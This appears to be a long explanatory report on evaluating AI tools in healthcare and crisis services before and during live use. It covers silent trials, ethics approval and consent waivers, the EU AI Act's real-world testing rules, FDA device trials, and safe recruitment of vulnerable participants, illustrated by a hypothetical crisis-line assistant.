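McCradden leads CANAIRI, the Collaboration for Translational Artificial Intelligence Trials, which argues that silent trials should be mandatory. Its first reason is that a tool that works in one hospital may fail in another, and a silent trial can show this before anyone relies on the tool. In Adelaide University's *Project CANAIRI*, McCradden calls the silent trial an "algorithm graveyard", based on her experience at a Toronto children's hospital. Models that cannot work there fail early, so the hospital can focus on the others.

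In *Artificial Intelligence, in context*, McCradden, London and colleagues (2025) also argue that these trials should cover more than accuracy. A hospital could use one to choose an alert threshold, check data security, test fairness among its own patients and consult those patients. The group is also building a toolkit for hospitals, according to Health AI Partnership's *The CANAIRI in the coal mine*.

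Official approval does not guarantee that a device has been tested on live data. HealthDay (2026) reports that only 2.5% of 1,357 AI devices authorised in the United States were linked to a registered prospective trial. Silent trials may go unregistered, so the share tested on live data could be higher. Even so, hospitals had widely adopted Epic's sepsis model before outside researchers found that it predicted sepsis poorly.

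Silent trials add cost and delay, but computing is often a small part of the expense. *An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events* (Gallifant, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a silent trial of a language-model system that reads cancer patients' notes for side effects of immunotherapy. At about two cents a note, processing 884 notes would cost less than $20. Checking the answers costs much more, because staff have to read the notes. In a later part of the study, staff took a median of seven minutes to review a note unaided, so 884 notes would take more than 100 hours. The trial was still worthwhile because the system scored clearly lower than it had on stored notes, although the two sets of measures were not identical.

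Connecting the system to local records is the other large expense. Campanella and colleagues' software reduces it, but each institution still has to build its own data links, and the team has not yet measured how much effort the software saves. A hospital that goes on to use the system would need most of those links anyway. *AI as an intervention* also recommends silent trials as a check before expensive randomised trials. The expense is a more serious objection for small hospitals. El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues (2026) found in *Clinical AI Beyond Development* that hospitals differ substantially in their ability to evaluate and monitor AI. Requiring silent trials without providing shared tools or funding could restrict useful systems to rich hospitals, or encourage the minimal trials that Tikhomirov criticises.

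Delay matters most when the system would have helped. While the charity's assistant runs silently, people still wait for a reply at busy hours. How long a silent trial needs to run depends on how soon the system's outputs can be checked. Hunter and colleagues learned which of their models to use in three weeks, but it can take years to find out whether an infant's kidney will need surgery. Requiring six months for every system would be too long for some and too short for others. It would be better to require a silent trial for any system that could seriously harm someone, and to base its length on the progression criteria.

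The silent trial should also come before launch, so that it measures the predictions before they have changed the outcomes. Once staff act on a correct warning, they may prevent the event it predicted, and the warning then looks like a false alarm. El Arab and colleagues cite work showing that this can make a successful model appear to get worse.

### Systems that hold conversations

A silent trial cannot show how people react to the output, so Gallifant and colleagues ran a separate randomised study in which 17 research staff reviewed notes with and without the system. The system cut the median time per note from about seven minutes to four.

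A silent trial also limits what the team can learn about the output of a conversational system. Because users never see the assistant's replies, they can't respond to them, and the team can't observe how the conversation would have continued.

The charity can still run half of its system silently. The assistant reads each exchange between a user and a volunteer, and records whether it would have alerted a counsellor. It can also store the reply it would have sent to each message, for counsellors to compare later with what the volunteer wrote. Like the laboratory check on past conversations, this comparison tests only one reply at a time. It also uses messages written to a person, and users may tell a machine less.

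The nearest substitute for the missing conversation is to show the drafts to volunteers, who can send, edit or discard them. The charity then learns how often volunteers send a draft unchanged, what they remove, and whether drafting saves time. But this is no longer a silent trial, because a tired volunteer may send a bad draft, and even a discarded one may influence what the volunteer writes instead. Drafting therefore needs its own progression criterion and the same approval as other live use. To measure how drafts influence volunteers, the charity could withhold them for a random share of messages. It should test whether volunteers catch dangerous drafts by planting some in rehearsals, never in real conversations.

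### When a hidden output points to danger

In a silent trial, nobody acts on the model's output, which is hard to accept when the output suggests that someone is about to come to harm. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) describes a model that listed 100 people at risk of becoming homeless within a year. The researchers kept the list out of decisions about who received help with rent. Over the following year, 22 of the 100 used homelessness services. The researchers report that the model would have directed help to 17 people whom the existing process missed.

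The list turned out to be useful, but when the researchers drew it up they had no live evidence of how often it would be right, and a prediction from an untested system is weak grounds for intervening in someone's life. The kidney model shows the danger of acting on such a prediction, since following its hidden output would have meant investigating every child.

This changes once a qualified person examines the evidence behind the output and agrees with it. A radiologist who opens a flagged X-ray and sees a tumour that the report missed should tell the treating doctor, regardless of the trial protocol. It is harder to decide whether the team has a duty to examine such evidence while there is still time to help.

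Some teams design silent trials so that they don't have to decide whether to act on the AI's findings for individual patients. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes a trial of chest X-ray software in which reviewers examined the outputs afterwards, on anonymised data, and took no action for individual patients. This protected privacy and kept an untested system from influencing care, but it also made it difficult to help anyone whose cancer the software had found and the radiologist had missed.

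Leaving a system's outputs unchecked during a silent trial is easier to defend when checking them would take a lot of work, but sometimes it takes little. In *Artificial intelligence-assisted double reading of chest radiographs*, software disagreed with 5,289 of 25,104 reports. One radiologist reviewed all the disagreements in under five hours and found 47 clinically relevant misses. More than 99% of the flags were wrong or unimportant, so nobody should have acted on them unchecked, but the review took an average of only about six minutes for each relevant miss found.

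The closest published guidance for the charity concerns studies that monitor people at risk of suicide through their phones. For their *Consensus Statement on Ethical & Safety Practices for Conducting Digital Monitoring Studies*, Nock, Kleiman and colleagues (2020) surveyed a panel of researchers, clinicians, ethicists, lawyers and people with lived experience. Of those who answered, 94% thought researchers should contact a high-risk participant directly. The same share wanted a response to imminent risk within 24 hours, and 72% wanted one within 12. They did not agree on how to define the level of risk, and split evenly on whether to call emergency services, partly because police visits can endanger the person.

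These experts were mainly considering what participants report about themselves, which is stronger evidence than a hidden score. Jacobson, Bentley and colleagues (2020), in *Ethical dilemmas posed by mobile health and machine learning in psychiatry research*, ask whether an algorithm still under development should ever trigger an intervention, and leave the question open. *SIMON*, a 2021 plan for a study of suicidal thoughts, rules out responding to risk in real time, on the grounds that there is no agreed way to measure acute risk and that phones upload the data only when they have Wi-Fi. Instead, the study tells participants in advance whether their answers will trigger any action, and repeatedly shows them crisis lines.

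The charity has less excuse for not responding, because its data arrive immediately, trained counsellors are on duty, and it expects about 19 hidden alerts a day. A counsellor outside the research team could read each alert that the volunteer has not already escalated, while the conversation is still going on, and step in if the danger looks real. The system should lock its record first so that the check cannot change the assistant's prediction. Stepping in then affects the trial very little, because the charity is measuring whether the assistant recognised the crisis, not what happened to the person afterwards. In a trial that predicts an outcome, such as a patient's collapse, intervening can change the result, so the researchers should report their figures with and without the cases in which someone intervened. Volunteers also need to know that they cannot rely on the check, since it covers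 only crises the assistant notices.

If a team cannot check its alerts in time, it should explain why to the ethics committee before the trial starts. Committees can waive consent for a silent trial, so the people in it may not know it is happening and may never have received the warning that SIMON's participants did.

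## Ethics approval, consent and the law

An ethics committee, which Americans call an institutional review board or IRB, is the independent body that approves research on people. It can protect people only in trials it reviews, so a team must first work out whether its test counts as research. In the United States, the Common Rule, which governs federally funded research on people, defines research as a systematic investigation designed to contribute to generalisable knowledge. Testing a product counts if it has that aim. The rule covers projects in which researchers interact with living people to learn about them, or use private information that identifies them.

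If the charity reread last year's conversations to see how many crises its volunteers missed, this would probably count in Britain as service evaluation, which needs no research ethics committee. *A Remotely Delivered GLP-1RA–Supported Specialist Weight Management Program*, an evaluation of a weight-loss service, qualified because it used existing anonymous data, changed nothing about the care and had no control group. A test of a new AI assistant is a poor fit for this category because the charity would be finding out whether an unproven system works. A team in doubt should describe its plan to a committee before collecting any data, and keep the written answer.

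### Review that grows with the risk

*Streamlining IRB review of AI human subjects research (AIHSR)* (Eto, Miller and colleagues, 2026) recommends that committees review an AI project in three steps: training on stored data, testing without anyone acting on the outputs, and real use. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* (Longo, Merone and colleagues, 2026) matches these steps to the levels of review that American committees already use. Exempt studies need little or no committee review, one or more experienced members can review expedited studies, and the full board meets to review the riskiest studies.

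| Testing | Usual American review | What the committee needs to see |
|---|---|---|
| Stored records | Exempt or expedited | Where the data came from, how the team removed identifying details, which groups are missing |
| Rehearsal | Usually expedited | Laboratory results, the scenarios, support for participants who become upset |
| Silent trial | Expedited, with a decision on whether the system is a medical device | Laboratory results for each subgroup, proof that staff cannot see the output, a plan for hidden outputs that point to danger |
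| Live use | Full board | Rehearsal and silent trial results set against the progression criteria, known faults, stopping rules |

Neither paper treats rehearsal separately. It belongs with the stages in which nobody acts on the AI's outputs, but its participants need to give consent because they take part in person.

Eto and colleagues want every application to begin by stating what the system does, for whom, in what setting, and which decisions it must not be used for. The charity might write that its assistant answers texts from adults and alerts a counsellor to crises, and that it operates only in languages in which it has passed testing and only while a counsellor is on duty. The assistant must not contact the police or advise on medication doses. If a later application includes teenagers, the committee can see from the earlier statement that the existing evidence doesn't cover them.

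Before a system goes live, Eto and colleagues expect test results from diverse groups, a risk assessment, records of each version and reports on how people used it. The committee should also see every attempt at each progression criterion, because a pass means much less after four failures.

Once the system is live, people must be able to override it without penalty and should normally know that an AI is involved. The team needs a monitoring plan that states what will be measured, who is responsible and which results would lead the team to suspend the trial. The team also needs a plan for switching the system off, because participants may have come to rely on it.

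More than 20 institutions have adopted or adapted the framework, but the evidence that it works is mainly reviewers' reports that they feel more confident. Eto and colleagues criticise an earlier set of AI questions for IRBs because its pilot study measured how easy reviewers found it, not whether participants were safer. Their own framework has the same weakness, but it is still a sensible way to organise review because the committee can approve work on stored data without judging a live trial that nobody has designed yet.

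### When a committee may waive consent

*Extracting Pulmonary Embolism Diagnoses*, which used GPT-4o to check radiology reports for signs of a blood clot in the lung, received a waiver of written consent on the usual American grounds. The committee found that the research carried no more than minimal risk, could not practicably go ahead without the waiver, and would not harm patients' rights or welfare. The researchers had to give patients more information later where appropriate. Under the Common Rule, researchers who use identifiable data must also explain why anonymous data would not be enough. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States, has allowed similar waivers for minimal-risk studies since 2024.

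The charity's silent trial could meet these conditions. Asking for consent would make people in distress read a form before they got help. Those who completed it would probably be calmer, so the trial would miss many of the crises it needs to include. The committee should still look closely at the plan for hidden alerts, since a counsellor may intervene in a conversation because of a program the person doesn't know about.

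Researchers can still tell people about a study when an ethics committee has waived consent. *Implementation of New Technologies in an Aged Care Social Day Program* describes an Australian study in which researchers watched older people use new devices. The committee waived consent for these observations, provided that staff announced each session so that people could leave the room. The charity could similarly publish a notice on its website and add a line to its automatic first message, with a word that people can text to opt out.

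Terms of service are a poor substitute for either consent or a waiver. Crisis Text Line, an American charity, was heavily criticised for giving a company, Loris.ai, data from its crisis conversations. *Crisis Text Line and Loris.ai Controversy Highlights the Complexity of Informed Consent* quotes danah boyd, a former chair of the charity's board, admitting that people in crisis "were not consenting to be studied" and that nobody would read the terms. The weight-loss service also relied on a privacy policy that people accepted when they registered, but this is easier to defend for someone joining a programme than for someone texting a crisis line.

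The committee should not extend the waiver to live use, where the risk is more than minimal and people interact with the system directly. But people in crisis are poorly placed to decide whether to join a trial, so the charity could invite people who have used the line before, at a calm moment, to agree in advance to use the assistant if they write again.

The consent process also has to make refusal a real option. If the assistant replies at once and a volunteer takes 40 minutes, a frightened person will accept the assistant whatever the consent form contains. The trial should not take volunteers away from the ordinary queue, and anyone who refuses should wait no longer than they would have without the trial.

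### Capacity, representatives and children

Consent requires capacity, which is the ability to make the particular decision. Under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, which applies in England and Wales, a person has capacity if they can understand the relevant information, retain it long enough to make the decision, weigh it and communicate a choice. Assessors start by presuming that an adult has capacity, and a diagnosis of dementia or depression is not enough on its own to show otherwise.

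The team can check understanding by asking people to explain in their own words what the AI does, what could go wrong and what help they would get if they refused. Someone who believes the assistant is a counsellor has misunderstood the most important point. Capacity to consent can also vary. A care home resident may follow an explanation of the night robot in the morning and be confused by it at bedtime, so the team should ask for consent when the resident understands best and check again later.

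The Declaration of Helsinki, which the World Medical Association last revised in 2024, is the main international standard for research with people who cannot consent. Researchers must seek consent from a legally authorised representative, who should consider what the person would have wanted. Researchers may include the person only if the research is likely to benefit them personally or carries minimal risk and burden. If the person can still express agreement (assent), researchers must seek that too and should respect a refusal. For example, if a daughter has agreed to a robot on her father's behalf but he pushes it away every night, the team should remove it.

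The next of kin, who would usually act as representative, may also be the wrong person to ask. On the charity's line, that could be the violent partner the user is writing about. A researcher who contacted the partner for permission might cause more harm than the assistant would. If nobody safe can act as representative, the charity should leave the user out of the trial and connect them with a volunteer.

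For research with children, American rules generally require a parent's permission and the assent of any child old enough to give it. Failing to object does not count as assent. Under the Common Rule, an ethics committee can waive parental permission if requiring it would not protect the child, for instance in research on abuse or neglect, and if the researchers provide another safeguard. The FDA's rules for children in device trials have no such waiver. A trial for teenagers in violent homes might therefore be possible under the Common Rule but not under the FDA's rules.

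The 2024 Declaration of Helsinki requires researchers to weigh the harm of excluding people who are hard to protect against the harm of including them, because leaving a group out of research can prolong its poorer health. It also treats vulnerability as something that can change with circumstances. The 2013 version allowed research on a vulnerable group only if researchers could not do it with a less vulnerable one. The 2024 version also allows it if excluding the group would continue or worsen its disadvantages. Both versions require the research to respond to the group's health needs.

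A committee can apply this by comparing the people who will use the finished product with those the trial would admit. If the charity excluded everyone who had ever attempted suicide, it would learn little about the users for whom a missed alert is most dangerous. Including them later in the trial, with closer supervision, would be more consistent with the Declaration.

### What participants need to know

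Longo and colleagues consider the standard hospital consent form inadequate for live AI. They would replace it with a "Transparency Statement" that describes the AI's role, how well it performed in testing, its known failures, and risks such as bias and declining accuracy. For the charity, an honest form would cover at least these points:

- Known failures. "In your language, the assistant missed none of 299 test crises that people wrote for us. It could still miss almost one in a hundred. It sometimes misunderstands people who hint at danger."
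- Who watches the session, and when. "A counsellor reads every message as it arrives" is a very different promise from "staff review some conversations the next day".
- What happens in a crisis: who will contact the person, how quickly, and whether staff might call the police without asking first.
- Whether the model may change during the trial, and whether the team would then ask for consent again.
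- Who receives the conversations, including the company that supplies the model, and whether anyone may use them for training or sell them. People should be able to refuse this and still take part.
- How to withdraw, what happens to data already collected, and how to reach a volunteer straight away.

The consent form should be short, with these points first. Many patients in the AMIE clinic study did not trust the system's privacy, so a general assurance of privacy probably won't be enough. The charity can test the form during rehearsals by asking volunteers to explain it back. It also has to deliver the form safely, since a partner may read the participant's phone.

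### Real-world testing under the EU AI Act

European law requires a second approval for some systems. The AI Act mostly exempts research and testing before a product goes on sale, but it does not exempt testing in real-world conditions. The rules for a live trial therefore do not apply to laboratory tests and rehearsals.

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 60* reproduces the main provision as amended this year. It covers high-risk systems tested outside a regulatory sandbox, a scheme in which an authority supervises the development of a new system. Originally Article 60 reached only the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring, policing and the triage of emergency calls. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) extended it to AI in products under Section A of Annex I, which include medical devices, toys and lifts.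 Other European and national laws on testing those products continue to apply.

The developer must send a testing plan to the national market surveillance authority and wait for approval. If the authority does not answer within 30 days, the plan counts as approved, except in countries whose law does not recognise tacit approval, where the developer needs an explicit authorisation. Tacit approval keeps a slow authority from blocking useful work, but it also lets a trial begin before any official has read the plan. Under Article 60, the developer must still obtain any ethics review that other law requires.

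A test may last up to six months, and the developer can extend it by another six after notifying the authority and explaining why. Qualified people must oversee the test, and participants can withdraw without giving a reason and ask for their personal data to be deleted. The developer must report any serious incident and immediately reduce the danger or, failing that, suspend or end the test. The authority can inspect without warning, and the developer is liable for damage under ordinary liability law.

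Two of Article 60's conditions are weaker or harder to apply than they look. The article requires appropriate protection for people who are vulnerable because of age or disability, but it does not mention dependence or danger at home. A 35-year-old with a violent partner may not be covered, so the ethics committee has to supply that protection. The article also requires that people can effectively reverse and disregard the system's predictions, recommendations and decisions. A counsellor can cancel a false alert, but nobody can undo the effect of a cruel reply once the user has read it. The charity could meet this condition more easily if a volunteer approved each reply before it was sent.

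For consent under Article 61, participants must be told the purpose of the test, its possible inconvenience, its conditions and length, their right to refuse or withdraw, how to have an output reversed or disregarded, and whom to contact. The developer must document the consent and give participants a copy. The European Commission's *Recital 141* distinguishes consent to take part from consent to the use of personal data under data protection law, so one signature may not cover both.

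Article 60 of the AI Act has no general provision for waiving consent. This creates a problem for silent trials, which may well count as real-world testing because they run on live cases. But the Act defines a subject as someone who "participates" in the testing, and it is unclear whether this includes a patient whose scan is analysed by a hidden model. A hospital that has a waiver from its ethics committee should ask the authority whether it also needs consent under the Act.

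The one express exception is for law enforcement. Police may test a system without consent if asking for it would prevent the test, but neither the test nor its outcome may have any negative effect on the people involved, and the police must delete those people's personal data afterwards. Read strictly, the ban on negative effects rules out stopping or questioning someone because of the system's output, which would leave the police with little more than a silent trial. People who don't know about the test also can't withdraw or complain, so their protection depends heavily on inspection by the authority.

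### Vehicles, machines and the dates that apply

The new Article 60a covers products in Section B of Annex I, such as cars, aircraft and trains. The European Union also moved machinery into this group, so Article 60a may apply to many robots, including the one in the care home. Each country can choose whether to allow tests of these products. If it does, it must adopt a framework, notify the Commission before using it, and require the developer to agree a testing plan with the authority. Most of Article 60's safeguards carry over, including consent, the time limits and the protection of vulnerable groups.

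Neither the requirement for reversible outputs nor tacit approval carries over. Dropping reversibility is understandable, because a collision cannot be reversed, but it removes the clearest limit on what a machine may do to someone during a test. The frameworks must ensure "a high level of protection" for health, safety and fundamental rights, but each country has to decide what that means for a robot moving around a bedroom.

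Articles 60 and 61 have applied since 2 August 2026, and Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation extending real-world testing* gives the same date for the new testing provisions. The main requirements for high-risk systems apply from 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and from 2 August 2028 for products under Annex I. Until then, a developer who tests a system on a few volunteers may have to meet Article 60's conditions, while one who simply releases it does not yet have to meet the Act's standards for accuracy and human oversight. Other laws, including those on medical devices, still apply to both. The rules for classifying systems as high-risk are also delayed, so it is uncertain how firmly authorities can enforce Article 60 in the meantime.

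### Device trials in the United States

What American law requires depends on whether the system is a medical device and how much harm it could do in the study. A device that could seriously endanger participants' health, safety or welfare is a significant risk device. To test one, the sponsor (the organisation responsible for the trial) needs approval from both an IRB and the FDA. The FDA's approval is called an investigational device exemption because it lets the sponsor supply a device that is not yet legal to sell. If the IRB has approved the trial, it may begin 30 days after the FDA receives the application unless the agency objects.

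A device without significant risk needs only IRB approval and compliance with simpler rules on labelling, consent, monitoring and records. The sponsor first judges the risk, the IRB can disagree, and the FDA makes the final decision. Some diagnostic tests are exempt from most of these rules if they are non-invasive and doctors confirm the result by an established method. A silent trial of software that reads scans might qualify. If the charity's assistant counts as a device, live use would probably carry significant risk, because a missed crisis could lead to a death.

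### The FDA's hypothetical AI therapist

On 6 November 2025, the FDA asked its Digital Health Advisory Committee how to evaluate generative AI for mental health. The FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) describes the hypothetical product the members discussed. In this scenario, a doctor prescribes a chatbot to an adult with major depression who has refused to see a therapist. The chatbot, built on a large language model, imitates a conversation with a human therapist, and the patient uses it alone at home.

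Members saw a benefit for people who cannot get therapy or will not accept it. They wanted a doctor to examine the patient first and agree with the patient on a plan in case the symptoms got worse. They also suggested a button in the app for getting further help with one tap.

The FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025) gives more detail on the evidence they wanted before the product went on sale:

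- a comparison with something better than a waiting list
- as few exclusions from the trial as possible
- measures of daily functioning as well as scores on a depression questionnaire
- the rate at which the device misses safety events
- testing in steps, starting under a clinician's supervision

A waiting list is a weak comparison because people who get any attention may feel better than people still waiting. The FDA's briefing paper *Generative Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices* (2025) notes the high placebo response in this field and describes trials that give the control group a sham product, similar in every way except the therapy. Admitting a wide range of patients makes the result more useful but includes people at greater risk, which is a good reason to begin under supervision.

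The FDA then asked about three changes that would make the chatbot riskier: selling it without a prescription, letting it diagnose depression by itself, and extending it to several conditions. Members would consider sale without a prescription only for mild depression that a clinician had already diagnosed, and they wanted evidence as strong as for supervised use. They thought current systems could not reliably rule out other illnesses or detect suicidal thoughts.

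The committee members fell silent when the FDA asked about prescribing the chatbot to children. Law360 reports that the chair, Ami Bhatt, said, "Our committee is so concerned that we don't know what to say." The members then asked for large trials in children, run with specialists, and continuous oversight by clinicians. Michael Abrams of the campaign group Public Citizen argued that children should not use autonomous AI therapy until it has proved safe and effective in adults. His position is compatible with the Declaration of Helsinki if the chatbot is then tested in children before doctors prescribe it to them, but not if the adult results are taken as sufficient.

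The committee only gives advice, and its discussion changed no rules. At the time, the FDA had authorised more than 1,200 AI devices, none of them for mental health. The law firm Hogan Lovells wrote after the meeting that the agency had not yet authorised a generative AI device for any clinical purpose. On 6 January 2026, the FDA updated its guidance on low-risk wellness products and on software that supports clinical decisions. Boubker (2026), in *Digital Health Policy*, describes the changes as relaxing the rules.

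### Products sold as wellness tools

The evidence the committee wanted would be required only for products that count as devices. American law defines a device largely by its intended use. Software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and has no connection with a disease is not a device. The FDA also chooses not to enforce its requirements for some low-risk software that does count as a device, such as an app that offers psychiatric patients a coping skill each day. According to the agency's briefing paper, most mental health apps on the market are sold for wellness, and the agency has not reviewed them.

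At the meeting, Thomas Hull of Slingshot AI defended this arrangement. His company's app, Ash, helps people with stress and relationships, and repeatedly tells them that it cannot diagnose and does not replace professional care. Diana Zuckerman of the National Center for Health Research replied, in effect, that the categories overlap, because a vulnerable user can move quickly from a mild problem to a crisis. She also doubted that people who avoid therapy would follow warnings to seek it. Her argument is stronger on safety, because a disclaimer does not change what people write to the app. However, a strict rule for every supportive chatbot could remove help that some people have no substitute for.

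The FDA can infer a product's intended use from its design and distribution, as well as from the company's claims. An app that asks users about suicidal thoughts and scores their answers would therefore be hard to pass off as a relaxation aid.

The gap also affects research, because a company that tests a wellness chatbot on its own customers without federal money may fall outside both the Common Rule and the FDA's device rules. Many companies have no ethics committee of their own, but independent committees review studies for a fee. A developer should use one if its silent trial shows that users regularly disclose suicidal thoughts, however the product is labelled.

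## Recruiting diverse participants safely

After a committee approves a live trial, the team has to decide whom to invite. Excluding people at high risk protects them only until release. After that, they may use the system without monitoring, even though it was never tested on them.

Some studies of mental health chatbots have protected suicidal people by excluding them. *Demographic and clinical characteristics associated with anxiety and depressive symptom outcomes* describes a 2022 trial of Woebot, a chatbot for anxiety and low mood, in adults recruited through social media adverts. The trial excluded anyone who was planning to end their life, had attempted suicide in the past year, or had ever been diagnosed with bipolar disorder or psychosis. The participants in *User-Friendly Chatbot to Mitigate the Psychological Stress of Older Adults*, a Taiwanese study, were psychiatric outpatients,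 but all of them could read, actively used a mobile phone and had no suicidal thoughts. These limits are reasonable in a first study. But suicidal people will eventually use a chatbot for depression, and neither study can show how it would respond to them.

### Who should take part first

The most cautious approach is to start with people at lower risk and invite those at higher risk once the system has met a progression criterion. Faults that affect everybody, such as a confusing first screen, then appear first among people who can cope with them better. Patricia Arean, a former division director at the US National Institute of Mental Health, gave similar advice at the advisory committee's meeting on AI therapy. According to the FDA's summary, she wanted later-stage trials to include people with several conditions because they reflect the real-world population.

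The drawback of testing lower-risk participants first is that the higher-risk group may never be tested. After a successful first trial, the developer has results good enough to advertise and little reason to pay for a harder test. The team should therefore set aside money for the higher-risk group before it recruits anyone, and should not release the system to that group until its part of the trial is finished.

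Public Citizen's proposal follows the same order, keeping autonomous therapy software from children until it has been proven in adults. Abrams added in *Testimony to FDA’s Digital Health Advisory Committee* that it might never be suitable for children. Caution is reasonable because a child is less able than an adult to recognise bad advice. But success in adults would reveal little about how teenagers write or what they hide. Waiting also doesn't keep teenagers away from chatbots. A speaker from the American Psychological Association told the same meeting that many already turn to general-purpose models for support. If therapy software is never suitable for children, they would have to be kept from getting it after release as well as left out of trials.

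The same testimony contains a strong argument against automatic exclusion. Abrams cites pulse oximeters, the clips that measure oxygen in the blood, as a reason for diverse trials. They often give wrong readings for people with dark skin, and data from the Covid-19 pandemic revealed this when the devices were already in wide use. A sensible rule is to accept an exclusion only if the team can name the harm it prevents and the later study that will cover the people left out.

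A team can also run two groups at the same time and supervise the higher-risk group more closely. At the charity, one counsellor might watch four conversations at once for most participants, but only one for a participant who has attempted suicide. Both groups use the same version of the assistant, and the developers hear about the higher-risk group's problems while they can still change the design. However, close supervision is expensive and can make a system look safer than it is. If the counsellor often steps in early, the trial tests the assistant and the counsellor together and shows little about the assistant alone.

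Including affected users early, under tight limits, makes most sense when the system is meant for people at high risk and testing it with others would not reveal its faults. *A conversational agent as a virtual therapist for patients diagnosed with schizophrenia* describes a trial of Terabot in a Warsaw hospital. The researchers recruited inpatients whose condition had stabilised and who used Terabot alongside a full therapy programme on the ward. Testing with healthy volunteers could not have shown how people with schizophrenia would respond to it. But we can't tell from stable patients with staff nearby what would happen to someone relapsing alone at home, so later trials would have to loosen the limits one at a time.

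Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues point out that care homes, unlike private homes, usually have staff on site. A frail care home resident may therefore be a safer first user of the night robot than a healthier person who lives alone.

Under the World Health Organization's *Ethical and safety recommendations for intervention research on violence against women* (2016), women whose lives or whose children's lives are at risk should not take part, however the trial is arranged. Researchers should refer them directly to services such as a shelter. Someone in immediate danger needs help straight away, and an unproven intervention may not provide it. The exclusion depends on present danger rather than history, so the charity could refer a woman who is in danger today and invite her again once she is safe. If she joins and later writes in a crisis, the counsellor watching the conversation should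 take over.

### Choosing the differences that matter

No trial can include enough of every kind of person, so the team should ask which differences could change the system's errors. It can do this by following a case through the system, from the user's first action to the outcome. For the charity's assistant, language and spelling affect what the model receives, and age may affect how people hint at danger. Someone who shares a phone may not dare to write certain things. Someone who uses a screen reader may not notice that a counsellor has joined. Height affects none of this, but it might well affect how accurately a robot detects falls.

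As in rehearsals, 29 people give a 95% chance of seeing a fault that affects one user in ten. Each group tested separately needs its own 29 participants, so five languages need 145. Covering every combination of five languages, two age groups and two devices (phone and computer) would take 580.

It is usually better to set a separate minimum for each characteristic, such as age, language or device, so that an older Polish speaker with a phone counts towards three minimums. However, the trial may then miss a fault that affects only one combination of characteristics. If the team has a specific reason to worry about a combination, such as older people typing in a second language on a phone, it should set a minimum for that as well.

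These numbers are only enough to find common problems, not missed crises. If a group falls short of its minimum, the charity should keep recruiting or leave that group out of the launch.

### Quotas, oversampling and referral

If the charity accepted people in proportion to its traffic, a language used in 5% of conversations would supply about seven of the 145 participants. The charity could raise that number in several ways.

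| Method | How it works | What it needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quotas | The team recruits until each group reaches its number | A steady flow of volunteers | The people who are easiest to reach fill the places |
| Oversampling | The team draws names at random from a list, taking a larger share of small groups | A list of possible participants | The list could leak, and many of those drawn may decline |
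| Referral | Participants invite people they know | Participants who are willing to pass on invitations | People resemble those who invited them, and an invitation may expose someone |

Quotas are the simplest way to recruit diverse participants, but people who don't represent a group well can still fill its quota. If university students fill all 29 places for Polish speakers, researchers will learn little from the trial about older Polish speakers who rarely use a computer.

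Oversampling avoids some of this because the team invites people at random. The team then has to adjust the overall results, since small groups make up a larger share of the trial than of the service. Suppose 6 of the 29 people who use the small language encounter a serious fault, and none of the other 116 do. The overall rate is 4.1% in the trial but would be about 1% in the service, where that language makes up 5% of the traffic. The decision about launching in that language should still depend on the rate among the people who use it, which is 21%.

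Referral can reach people who avoid institutions and don't appear on any list. But friends tend to have similar experiences, so participants recruited this way provide less information than the same number of unconnected people. Suppose six people each bring in four others, and results within each group of five correlate at 0.3. By the survey formula used earlier, these 30 participants provide only as much information as about 14 independent ones. If none of them encountered a fault, the true rate could be as high as 20%, compared with just under 10% for 30 unconnected people.

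Referral is also the most dangerous method for the charity. If the team asked a participant to name friends with violent partners, she would have to reveal their secrets. She could instead pass on a neutral card, so that the team learns a friend's name only if the friend gets in touch. The team should not pay a bonus for each recruit, because that would give participants a reason to pressure their friends to join.

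The charity would probably do best to oversample from past users who have agreed to hear about research, then ask community organisations to help find people missing from its list.

### Community organisations as partners

WHO's *Putting Women First* (2001) recommends involving advocacy and service groups from the start, as full partners or as members of an advisory committee. These groups can advise on the study's design, question wording, interviewer training and the meaning of the results. Bellini, Tseng and colleagues (2023), in *SoK*, reviewed 196 papers on the digital safety of people at heightened risk of online attack or harm. Some researchers had invited a member of the group they were studying to join the team. Others had piloted their studies with people who were not at risk, or with advocacy groups in place of the people they represent.

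Unless a partner is paid and has some control, it is only helping to advertise the trial. The charity should pay the partner's usual rate for its time, starting with the first planning meeting. The agreement should let the partner add questions and reject any recruitment message it considers dangerous.

The partner should also see the findings before publication. Under WHO's 2001 guidance, researchers should discuss unexpected findings with community groups and present any objections alongside the results. But neither the partner nor the developer should be able to block publication, because other services may need to know about a dangerous fault.

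Recruiting through partners has a drawback too, because people who depend on an organisation may find it hard to refuse when its staff ask them to join a trial. Bellini and colleagues report that participants may confuse research with the service itself and feel they have to take part to get help. In clinics where doctors routinely ask about violence, WHO's 2016 guidance suggests that a doctor or nurse make the first approach rather than a researcher, but it warns that patients may defer to a health worker's request. Partner staff and health workers should therefore only mention the study. Someone with no influence over the person's care should explain it and ask for consent.

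Recruiting through an existing service can also give participants support beyond the AI being tested. *Real-World Testing of an Artificial Intelligence Conversational Agent* describes a trial of the chatbot Wysa among people who had been referred to three talking-therapy services in London and were waiting for therapy. They continued to receive standard care during the trial.

### Barriers, screening and people who don't join

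Online recruitment is fast. *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health* enrolled 160 people from across the United States in just over three weeks in October 2023 to compare two versions of Woebot. But participants had to own a smartphone, so a trial that needs people without one has to recruit them another way.

The charity can have native speakers write the invitation in each language and check that the consent form works with a screen reader. It can pay for mobile data, and hold set-up calls in the evening for people who work or look after children. Lending someone a phone makes it easier for them to take part but may endanger them, because a violent partner will want to know where it came from.

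Screening should also happen in steps, since people may not disclose violence when a stranger first contacts them. WHO's 2016 guidance describes WEAVE, an Australian study of how family doctors respond to domestic violence. The researchers mailed a questionnaire that mixed questions about violence with others on health topics such as smoking, alcohol and depression, and telephoned later. The charity's first form could ask only about language, age and device, so that a partner who found it would learn very little. A private call could then cover safety and explain the trial in full.

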